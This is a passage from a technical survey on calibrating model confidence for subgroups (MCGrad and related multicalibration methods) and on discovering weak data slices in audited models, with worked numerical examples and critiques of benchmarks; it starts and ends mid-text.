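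The argument assumes that training finds the best combination of all possible trees. In practice, the software builds each tree one split at a time. In the running example, only length and subject together reveal group A, so the first split gains nothing except by chance. With many other features available, the software might never split on length and subject together.

### Why a corrected model needs another check

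Suppose a model answers four other kinds of question, all equally common, with confidence 0.5. It is right on 90% of short science, 40% of short history, 40% of long science and 30% of long history questions. If each tree may split only once, the best sum of trees changes these confidences to 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. The mean residual is now zero on short, long, science and history questions. But the answers that still have confidence 0.5 are right only 40% of the time, so the corrected model is miscalibrated on a group defined by its corrected confidence.

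A second round can fix this, because the trees now receive the corrected confidence and can split on it. MCGrad repeats the procedure, training new trees on the output of the previous round. If the confidences stop changing, the old and new confidences in the equation are equal.

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, train only one set of trees. Earlier methods sorted confidences into bins and corrected each bin separately, so the result depended on the choice of bins. Jin and colleagues instead use trees with two levels of splits, typically one on the model's confidence and one on membership in a group. The user has to list the groups. Their guarantee has a condition, which they call loss saturation: a second run of the method must barely improve the squared error. They prove that the multicalibration error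 is then at most

√(ε_loss + ε_round)

where ε_loss is the improvement from a second run and ε_round is the squared error added by rounding the confidences for the evaluation. If these are 0.0001 and 0.0003, the limit is 0.02. A developer can check the condition by running the method twice, and Jin and colleagues found that it held on all their datasets. Their method matched or beat two methods that use bins.

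Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, give a more general theory of methods that feed the confidence back in as a feature. They study a version that minimises squared error and stops when no available correction lowers it by at least α. A function h can lower the error by E[h·r]²/E[h²], where r is the residual, so when the method stops, this quantity is below α for every available h. With α = 0.0001, if a tenth of the inputs belong to a given group and fall within a given range of confidence, their mean residual is at most √(0.0001/0.1) = 0.032.

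The final confidences still need rounding. Suppose the true probability alternates between 0.05 above and 0.05 below the model's confidence across thousands of narrow bands of confidence. The errors cancel over any wide interval, but the model is off by 0.05 at every exact confidence. Avoiding bins during training also doesn't reduce the amount of data the method needs, because the trees must be flexible enough to pick out confidence intervals, and more flexible trees need more data.

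### Two guards against overfitting

To avoid fitting noise, MCGrad stops before it has removed all correlation from the training data. It sets aside validation data, measures the log loss there after each round, and keeps the last round before the loss rises. It then retrains on all the data with that number of rounds. If even the first round increases the validation loss, MCGrad leaves the original confidences unchanged.

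This protects only the average log loss, although Tax and colleagues present it as protection against harming the model. Predictions for a small group can get worse while the average improves. Overall calibration can also get worse. On HMDA, a dataset of mortgage applications, the largest cumulative gap between confidence and outcomes rose from 0.0036 to 0.0044, while the log loss fell from 0.276 to 0.254.

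The second guard deals with confidences near 0 or 1. Suppose a leaf contains 200 inputs at confidence 0.01, and the event happens 1% of the time. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 has a positive outcome. Training uses the outcomes to set the trees' cut-offs, so such leaves will occur more often than that. Pushing the confidence in such a leaf toward zero can lower the training loss. But if the confidence fell to 0.0001, the expected total log loss on 200 new inputs in that leaf would rise from 11.2 to 18.4.

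Requiring a minimum number of inputs per leaf doesn't prevent this. MCGrad's default minimum is 160, which this leaf exceeds. MCGrad therefore also requires each leaf to have a total Hessian of at least 20, where the Hessian is the second derivative of the log loss with respect to the logit:

Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) ≥ 20

The leaf with 200 inputs has a total of only 1.98. At confidence 0.01, a leaf needs about 2,020 inputs, of which about 20 should be positive. At confidence 0.5, 80 inputs are enough. Lowering the minimum to 0.001, the software's usual value, made little difference on most benchmark datasets. The exception was the largest, with 3.2 million people, where the validation loss rose so early that training stopped after two rounds instead of ten.

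### Measuring evidence of miscalibration

Tax and colleagues evaluate MCGrad with the multicalibration error, or MCE, from *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper with several of the same authors. For each group, the measure finds the confidence interval with the largest total residual, in either direction, and compares that total with its expected random variation:

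MCE = max over groups g and intervals I of | Σ_{i in g, p_i in I} (y_i − p_i) | / √( Σ_{i in g} p_i (1 − p_i) )

In the running example, group A has 500 answers at confidence 0.7 and a mean residual of 0.1. If the interval includes all of them, the total residual is 50, the denominator is √(500 × 0.21) = 10.2, and the ratio is 4.9. With 50,000 answers and the same mean residual, the ratio would be 49. MCE therefore measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the error. Before correction, MCE was 4.0 on a medical dataset with 11,079 people and 87.3 on the dataset with 3.2 million. On the paper's absolute scale, the two errors were almost the same, at 0.027.

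### What MCGrad achieved on public data

The benchmark used 11 tabular datasets about income, health, credit and similar subjects, with logistic regression as the model to correct. Tax and colleagues measured MCE on a short list of groups of the kind a user might specify, and on a large set of groups generated by combining features. "Iterative correction" in the table is the original multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

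| Method | Average reduction in MCE, generated groups | Average reduction in MCE, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues | 11.9% | 51% |
| Iterative correction | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

Isotonic regression uses only the confidence. The other two baselines received the list of groups, but MCGrad did slightly better on those groups without it.

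MCGrad's large lead on the generated groups seems to come mostly from having more features. The appendix tests a variant that apparently received only the features that define the listed groups. On income data for the whole United States, the full version lowered MCE on the generated groups from 34.1 to 7.9, but the variant lowered it only to 29.6, close to the 31.0 of Jin and colleagues' method. On the listed groups, the variant scored 5.4 and Jin and colleagues' method 10.0, and the variant was also ahead on most of the other datasets. So MCGrad's algorithm does seem to have an advantage when the two methods have similar information.

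The full version also improved the model itself, cutting log loss on the same income data from 0.471 to 0.392. The restricted variant cut it to 0.461. Boosted trees can represent interactions between features that logistic regression can't, so part of the gain comes from predicting income better. The benchmark omits the obvious alternative of training boosted trees on all the data from the start.

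MCE more than doubled on 6 of the 11 datasets when MCGrad was limited to one round. This suggests that the corrected model needs another check, but some of the benefit of more rounds may come from the extra trees rather than from feeding the confidence back in. A round contains only 94 small trees with a low learning rate, while the full version used up to 35 rounds, or about 3,300 trees. Testing a single round with the same total number of trees would have separated the two effects.

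Each leaf in MCGrad's trees has an explicit definition, but a final confidence depends on thousands of leaves and is hard to interpret. MCGrad is therefore much better suited to correcting a model than to reporting where it fails. It takes about 20 microseconds per prediction. With 1,000 listed groups, Jin and colleagues' method took about 1,300 microseconds and the iterative correction about 5,000.

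### Deployment at Meta

Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. Tax and colleagues report on 27 models on Looper, a platform that tests a new version of a model against the current one on live traffic. The current versions were boosted trees with Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. The version with MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of the 27 models, and Meta deployed those 24.

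On a second platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 120 | 65 |
| Log loss improved | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| ECE improved | 86.0% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Median change in ECE | −53.8% | −58.2% |

In the second period, ECE rose by at least 26% for a tenth of the models. The researchers examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had defined the training and test data.

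These are a company's results on its own system, and outsiders can't check them because the models and data are private. They also don't measure calibration within groups. MCGrad can change a model's ranking of inputs, which Platt scaling normally preserves. For one Looper model, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on ranking, rose from 0.53 to 0.66, so some of the improvement must come from better predictions. The Looper results partly fill the gap in the benchmark, since the models that MCGrad improved were already boosted trees.

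Platt scaling may also be a weak baseline. In a test by Guy and colleagues on census data about laptop ownership, multicalibration error was about 0.05 before correction, below 0.04 after isotonic regression and 0.4 after Platt scaling.

### Is a separate correction necessary?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, a year before MCGrad, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found much less benefit from this kind of correction. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, with 10 to 20 listed groups in each, and measured the calibration error of the worst group. Their main objection is that examples used for the correction can't also train the model, so they compared each corrected model with an uncorrected one trained on all the examples.

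Models that were well calibrated overall, such as small neural networks and logistic regression, were usually fairly well calibrated on the groups too. On the medical dataset, a neural network's worst-group error was 0.086 without correction and 0.076 with the better of two multicalibration algorithms, a difference within the noise. Multicalibration improved badly calibrated models, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for extreme confidences, worst-group error fell from 0.287 to 0.104 with the iterative correction and to 0.122 with isotonic regression.

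The iterative correction gives exactly the same results for all six kinds of model on that dataset, probably because the chosen settings gave all the training data to the correction and none to the model. If so, the algorithm replaced the models instead of correcting them.

On images and text, the iterative correction reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases. For an image model that detects cancer in tissue samples, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression had a lower error (0.032) than the iterative correction (0.043).

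Tax and colleagues say their deployment contradicts two of these findings: that isotonic regression is often competitive, and that developers may have to give up some accuracy for better calibration on groups. Their own benchmark supports a narrower conclusion. It includes the measure that Hansen and colleagues used, on the same listed groups:

| Dataset | People | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | MCGrad |
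|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Mortgages | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Public health insurance | 1,123,374 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 0.040 |
| Travel time | 1,458,542 | 0.169 | 0.203 | 0.035 |

On the two smallest datasets, MCGrad was no better than isotonic regression, which matches the earlier finding. On the two largest in the table, isotonic regression slightly increased the worst group's error, while MCGrad removed most of it. Hansen and colleagues' largest tabular dataset had about 200,000 people, so they may have had too little data to see this difference. The starting error was also higher on the large datasets, which left more to correct.

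The trade-off between calibration and accuracy also depends on the amount of data. On the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the best accuracy by reserving 10% of the training data for the correction. Reserving 40% gave the best calibration for the worst group but lowered accuracy by about 2%. A company with abundant data can reserve enough for the correction without noticeably weakening the model.

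Jin and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that ordinary training often isn't enough. A developer can test whether it is enough for a particular model by training the model on all the data, applying isotonic regression, and checking whether a multicalibration method still improves calibration within the groups on held-out data.

### Groups from reasoning traces

The benefit also depends on which features are available. For a reasoning model, features can come from the intermediate steps it writes before answering, as well as from the prompt. Fedorova and colleagues derive groups from this intermediate text and add them to groups based on the question's topic. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks and then, in a separate call, judge whether each answer was correct. They used the probability of "True" in that judgement as the confidence to be corrected.

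Another model, Gemma4-31B, read each reasoning trace and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the trace expressed uncertainty, treated several answers as plausible, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Each question defined a group. The researchers then ran a version of the iterative correction that makes whichever change lowers the Brier score most at each step.

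A model can look well calibrated on a topic but be miscalibrated on groups of answers within it. In one example, 87 answers to computer security questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 after correction by topic. Their mean confidence was 76.1% and their accuracy was 74.7%. But the model was right on only half of the answers whose traces considered several plausible options, and on 90.6% of the rest. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such large differences are.

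They call an added group internally important if it provides a correction that the original groups don't. This means that either correcting the added group at some step reduces the error more than any correction based on the original groups, or the added group is still miscalibrated after the original groups have been corrected. They prove that a group that meets neither condition can't improve the Brier score.

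Meeting one of them doesn't guarantee an improvement. Suppose three equally common inputs have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 and confidences of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two inputs, the algorithm changes the confidences to 1, 0 and 0.2. If a second group contains all three, the algorithm instead raises both confidences of 0.2 to 0.8, their average true probability, because that is the largest single gain. All three inputs then have the same confidence, and the algorithm stops there with the tolerance in this example. The mean squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the second group.

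In the experiments, the added groups did help. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

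Calibration within topics stayed about the same, so the gain came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within a topic. Much of the gain depended on which model read the traces, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B the reductions were only 2% to 5%. A larger model may be better at detecting uncertainty, or its answers may partly reflect its own assessment of whether the reasoning is right. Asking Gemma4-31B directly whether each answer was correct would have helped separate these explanations.

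Groups based on the length of the trace and how often it contained hedging words like "perhaps" didn't need a reader. They reduced the Brier score by 7% to 9% on three benchmarks and by 1% on PopQA. The ten questions and the word lists still came from people, so the method only tests their ideas about where the confidence might be wrong. MCGrad could use the same answers as features and search for combinations of them.

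Corrections based on reasoning also transferred better to other benchmarks. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted a correction on TriviaQA and applied it to MMLU, the Brier score was 0.185 with topic groups and 0.128 with reasoning groups. But a correction fitted on PopQA, where the model was right only 21% of the time, gave 0.240 on MMLU even with reasoning groups, worse than the uncorrected confidence (0.233).

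## How are weak groups found when the model is only being audited?

An auditor often can't retrain a model or adjust its confidence. A hospital that has bought an X-ray classifier, for example, may only be able to run it on labelled images and see where it fails. Researchers call the search for groups with many errors slice discovery. Because the results go to a person, the members of a useful group must also share a trait that a person can recognise. A random sample of the model's errors usually has no such trait in common.

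Fedorova and colleagues used questions people had written beforehand to get groups from reasoning traces. Many slice discovery methods instead find the inputs on which the model does poorly first and describe them later.

### Searching combinations of attributes

The exception is data with recorded attributes, where a search can go directly through the group descriptions. Slice Finder, the system in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), either trains a decision tree or searches a lattice of groups, from single conditions such as "science" to combinations such as "short and science". It also corrects for testing many groups. SliceLine, explained in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), scores every group defined by one attribute on a mix of size and error, lists the worst, and moves on to pairs of attributes,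 then triples, up to a set depth. Adding a condition can only remove members, so once a group is too small, the search can skip every narrower version of it. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses a minimum size in the same way and extends the groups with the lowest p-values first.

In the running example of 1,000 questions, the first level reveals no weak groups, but the second reveals two, the short history questions and the long science questions, on which the model is wrong 40% of the time.

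Images don't come with columns of attributes to search, so *HiBug2* (2025) uses a vision-language model to tag each image. It then searches combinations of tags and drops those that match too few images.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

Without attributes, an auditor can look for groups in a network's internal features. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, which clusters the features of each class separately and then retrains the model with group DRO. The clustering relies on the idea that if a model does worse on one part of a class than on another, the two parts must lie at least partly in different places in its feature space. On Waterbirds, one cluster captured about 91% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 19% of that cluster. Such mixing makes a weakness look smaller than it is. The model's accuracy was 97.3% overall and 76.8%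 on the worst cluster, but 63.3% on the worst real group. On CelebA, the best cluster for blond men contained only about 14% blond men. Using features from BiT, a large pretrained image model, raised this to 93%, although the share of blond men captured fell from 88% to 68%.

Spotlight, from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searches for one region at a time instead of dividing up all the data. Each example gets a weight that falls from 1 at the region's centre μ to 0 at its edge:

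k_i = max(1 − τ·‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

where x_i is the example's position in the last hidden layer and τ sets how small the region is. The method moves and shrinks the region to maximise the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, since otherwise the region could shrink to a single bad error. To find another region, it lowers the losses of the examples already covered and searches again. On a classifier that guesses gender from photographs, the first region contained faces in profile and the second mostly young children. On a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, so simply reading the worst errors would have revealed little about the model. Results on chest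 X-rays and a question-answering dataset were less clear.

### How Domino forms its groups

Spotlight works with the loss, which can be the same for a false positive and a false negative. *Domino* keeps the two apart by modelling the true label and the prediction separately. It assumes that every example comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical position in an embedding space (a normal distribution), typical labels and typical predictions. The method chooses the groups that maximise:

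Σ_i ln Σ_j P(group j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

where z_i is the embedding of example i, y_i its true label and ŷ_i the model's prediction. The number γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with position.

Domino fits the groups by expectation maximisation, which alternates between computing how strongly each example belongs to each group and using those weights to update the groups. In a small example, four X-rays all show a collapsed lung, so the true label doesn't help to separate them, and each X-ray's position is a single number. Two groups of equal size currently have centres at 1 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, which stays fixed here for simplicity. The model misses 25% of cases in group 1 and 75% in group 2.

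The second X-ray is at position 1, and the model missed it. That position is e^(−2) = 0.135 times as likely under group 2 as under group 1, but a miss is three times as likely under group 2. With γ = 1, the product is 0.406, so the X-ray's membership in group 2 is 0.406 / 1.406 = 0.29. The table shows the memberships in group 2 for three values of γ, followed by the updated group.

| X-ray | Position | Model's answer | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
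|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Detected | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Second | 1 | Missed | 0.12 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Third | 3 | Detected | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Fourth | 4 | Missed | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| New centre of group 2 | | | 3.34 | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| New share missed in group 2 | | | 55% | 64% | 100% |

With γ = 0, group 2 consists mainly of two neighbouring X-rays, and the model detected one of them. With γ = 10, it consists of the two misses, although they lie far apart and a detected case lies between them. A higher γ therefore gives groups that have higher error rates but are less coherent. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10, and they advise lowering it when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the error rates are too low. A value of 10 is less extreme in practice than in this example because real embeddings have up to 256 dimensions (Domino compresses larger ones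 to 128), all of which contribute to the position term.

The groups Domino finds also depend on where the fitting starts. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from clusters of embeddings, the groups mixed different kinds of error, so Domino starts each group almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, such as the false negatives. It fits 25 groups and returns those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. This measure would miss a group with 50 false positives and 50 false negatives, because half of its labels and half of its predictions are positive. Starting each group from one kind of error makes such a group less likely. AGRO, the adversarial method, starts from Domino's clusters.

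### Naming a group in words

Domino usually takes its embeddings from CLIP or a similar model, which places images and text in the same space so that a picture lies near its description. To name a group, Domino averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average embedding of the class most common among them. It then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For ImageNet, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

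In tests on groups whose names were known, the correct name or a synonym came first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of group, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. The method can only return names from its list. It also describes how the images differ from the rest of their class, which may not be what caused the errors.

### Testing on planted groups

To check whether a method finds the right groups, researchers need to know beforehand which groups are weak. They usually choose an attribute that a dataset records, make a model perform poorly on a group defined by it, and hide the attribute from the method. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this 1,235 times with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made some groups rare in the training data, mislabeled examples in others, and created the rest by making an attribute correlate with the class, as chest drains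 do with a collapsed lung.

The score, Precision@10, is the fraction of the ten examples belonging most strongly to a discovered group that come from the planted one. Suppose a method returns three groups, whose top tens contain 9, 4 and 1 members of the planted group. Only the best match counts, so the score is 0.9. If the best match for a second planted group has 5 out of 10, the average score across the two planted groups is 0.7.

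Taking the best match raises the score expected by chance. If a planted group makes up 5% of the data, a random set of ten contains 0.5 members on average, but the best of ten random sets contains about 1.7, which gives a score of 0.17. Precision@10 also doesn't measure how much of the group a method finds, so a method can score 1.0 by finding ten members of a planted group of 500.

Domino found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs with rare or mislabelled groups, its mean Precision@10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method, when both used the same embeddings. Embeddings from CLIP and BiT did equally well on trained image models, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points.

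On groups created by a correlation, however, Domino did worse than a baseline that used each cell of the confusion matrix as a group. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses have no drain, so a list of its misses is mostly the planted group. That list scores well on Precision@10 even though it doesn't show what the images have in common.

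### What planted groups cannot show

A trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and the benchmark counts it as a mistake when a method reports one. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tried to remove this ambiguity with a synthetic benchmark, SpotCheck. They generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect whether a square was present. They gave the wrong label to every training image in certain chosen groups, called blindspots. The networks were then almost always wrong inside the blindspots and right 99% of the time outside them, which leaves little room for other weaknesses.

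Barlow uses a decision tree on image features. PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses the model's features to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third and clusters the result. A reported group matches a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's members belong to the blindspot. A method has found the blindspot if its matching groups together cover at least 80% of it. The researchers then repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

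| Method | Blindspots found, synthetic | Reported groups matching no blindspot, synthetic | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The rates of false reports exclude runs in which a method found no blindspot, so they are less reassuring than they look. Every method did worse when a model had more blindspots, often because the method merged several into one group. Most earlier benchmarks planted only one weakness per model, so their results were probably too optimistic. All methods except Spotlight also did worse on more narrowly defined blindspots.

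Even the results on photographs may overstate how well these methods find natural weaknesses. Training on wrong labels can make a model fail on nearly every image in a group, whereas a natural weakness might lower accuracy from 90% to 75%. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted and natural blindspots differ in ways that affect the methods. A planted group also has to come from an attribute that somebody recorded, so these tests can't show whether a method would find a group that nobody has thought of.

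### Groups based on concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that Domino's descriptions come from a separate model and may be unrelated to why the classifier failed. Its method audits concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts, such as "water background" or "medium size", and then predict the class from those concepts alone.

CB-SLICE considers only the examples the model got wrong. It switches each concept on and off and keeps the concepts that change the predicted class most. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, with an extra loss that favours groups whose members share both true and predicted concepts. It explains a group by reporting the concepts whose switching would most change an example's membership in that group.

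The table gives Precision@10 for one type of concept bottleneck model, trained on concepts and classes at the same time. MetaShift contains photos of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
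| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | – | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

CB-SLICE has the advantage of clustering only errors, which Konforti and colleagues suggest explains much of its lead. Running k-means on the errors alone would have shown how much of the lead this explains. CB-SLICE also had the advantage of concept lists that included the attributes defining the planted groups, such as the background in Waterbirds, so someone had already named what the method had to find.

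The explanations are more informative than the scores. In one Waterbirds group, the model classified landbirds as waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain its errors. On MNIST-Sum, CB-SLICE found that the model mistook a 3 on the right for a 2, a weakness nobody had planted. In other groups, every reported concept was correct but the final answer was wrong, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. More examples of the combination might fix such an error, but the misread 3 needs examples with more varied handwriting.

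### Testing a stated hypothesis

For object detection, an auditor needs to describe relationships as well as attributes. A bicycle may be hard to detect because a person partly hides it, but the separate tags "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" don't show which object hides which. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model writes some of them from general knowledge and derives others from captions of the images.

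GH-ESD then uses a vision-language model to check whether each object fits the sentence. The probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" is the object's match score. If the sentence describes a real weakness, the detector should make more errors on objects with higher scores. GH-ESD takes the objects with a score above 0.5, sorts them by score and fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2.

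This test is weak if the windows are small. Suppose a window contains five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails on the last three. The slope is 30, far above the threshold, but chance often produces such a pattern. The slopes the paper reports, such as 1.32, suggest that the actual windows cover a much wider range of scores. A stricter version, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, did about as well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77. Its results were stable after a correction for multiple testing.

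For the evaluation, three researchers studied the errors of several detectors on about 12,000 images and defined 21 groups of detection errors. Annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to these groups and to 21 more for segmentation, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. On the detection groups, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, and returned 102 groups to read, compared with 3,666. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that GH-ESD uses, rated 74% of GH-ESD's groups as relevant to a real group, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone scored 0.62 and those from captions alone scored 0.21, so most of the success came from weaknesses that a language model could have proposed without the data.

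The benchmark is easier than a real audit in one respect. It replaces every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer, so a method never has to distinguish a systematic weakness from scattered errors.

Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. The GH-ESD paper reports a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 to 0.72. This may be partly because Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where birds on the wrong background are rare.

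### Guiding the search with a few labels

An auditor who has noticed one strange error may want to know whether it belongs to a pattern. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, possibly because the model treats cold places as northern ones. In active slice discovery, a program picks an example, a person says whether it belongs to the suspected group, and the program uses the answer to refine the group and choose the next example.

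The experiments used online comments and the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. The program worked best when it requested labels for the comments where its predictions were least certain. For the group called "disagree", one of several based on readers' reactions, a small neural network identified membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Groups based on identity, such as comments that mention Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in each group share obvious words.

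These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing the size of the group. If "disagree" contained 20% of the comments, a program that always answered "no" would score 80%. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best test results across many configurations. Because the groups were existing categories in the dataset, the experiment measures how little effort a person needs to mark out a group they already suspect, rather than whether the model fails on it.

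Slice discovery has also been applied to coding agents. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups programming tasks by how an agent behaves on them, so that developers can rerun a few tasks from each group after changing the agent.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A group of images is only useful if the person looking at it can work out where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and a model that recognises objects in COCO photographs. The students saw sets of 20 images. Each set was a group found by Domino, a group found by PlaneSpot or a random sample of the model's errors. The students wrote down where they thought the model did badly, for example on photographs of broccoli on pizza.

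The researchers then looked for new images that matched each description. They found at least 15 such images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. By this standard, 73% of hypotheses from Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had beaten Domino in the tests with planted blindspots, so doing better in those tests doesn't guarantee that a method helps people more.

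The students found the groups from both methods easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions fitted an average of about 13 of the 20 images in a group, compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted well were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods.

Plumb and colleagues described how an auditor can overestimate how often a model fails on a group. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the 10% that the model misses. The auditor sees a coherent group of zebras with people, all of them errors, and concludes that the model always fails on such images. An auditor can't use a group selected for its errors to tell how often the model fails on all the images that fit the description.

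The three students who saw each group also often described it differently. They all gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, and all disagreed for 30%. An auditor should therefore treat a description as a guess and test it on new images, including those the model gets right.

### Hard questions and wrong confidence

Even when an audit correctly identifies a weak group, the model may do poorly on it only because its cases are hard. Sohoni and colleagues call the lowest worst-group error that any model could achieve the inherent hardness of a task. In a dataset of skin lesions, their method, GEORGE, found a cluster of harmless lesions, most of which doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied group. Retraining with GEORGE's clusters gave 0.876 on that group, and retraining with the true groups gave 0.875. These results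 suggest that the photographs may not contain enough information to do better, though they don't prove that no model could.

A hospital would still want to know about such a group, because it could send those patients for a biopsy. But finding one isn't evidence that the model's confidence is wrong. In the running example, a search for errors would keep returning group B even after a correction had calibrated the model for that group.

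A search for high loss can even rank a hard but calibrated group above a miscalibrated one. The average log loss is 0.673 in a group where the model is calibrated at confidence 0.6, but only 0.435 in a group where its confidence is 0.9 and 85% of its answers are right. Spotlight would therefore select the calibrated group over the overconfident one. It would also miss a group where the model is right 95% of the time but only 80% confident.

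To look for miscalibration, an auditor has to compare confidence with accuracy, for instance by giving Spotlight the residuals instead of the losses. The auditor also has to define the group without using the true label. GEORGE, SpotCheck and the study by Johnson and colleagues all search within one true class at a time, which is reasonable for finding missed cases but misleading for calibration. For example, a calibrated model that gives 1,000 patients a 70% chance of a collapsed lung has a mean residual of +0.3 on the 700 who have one. If the search finds "X-rays without a chest drain", the auditor therefore has to collect all such X-rays, with and without a collapsed lung, before checking the confidence.

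## When is a discovered group only noise?

Even a clearly described group may exist only in the sample the auditor searched. Whether an answer is right depends partly on chance, and a flexible search that uses the outcomes can nearly always find something the wrong answers share.

### A finder that memorises the outcomes

Suppose the group finder for the 1,000 answers at confidence 0.7 is a large neural network. It can memorise which answers were right, and put those 700 in one group and the 300 wrong ones in another. The mean residuals are then +0.3 and −0.7. Group-ECE, the average squared group residual that the finder of Wang and colleagues tries to raise, is:

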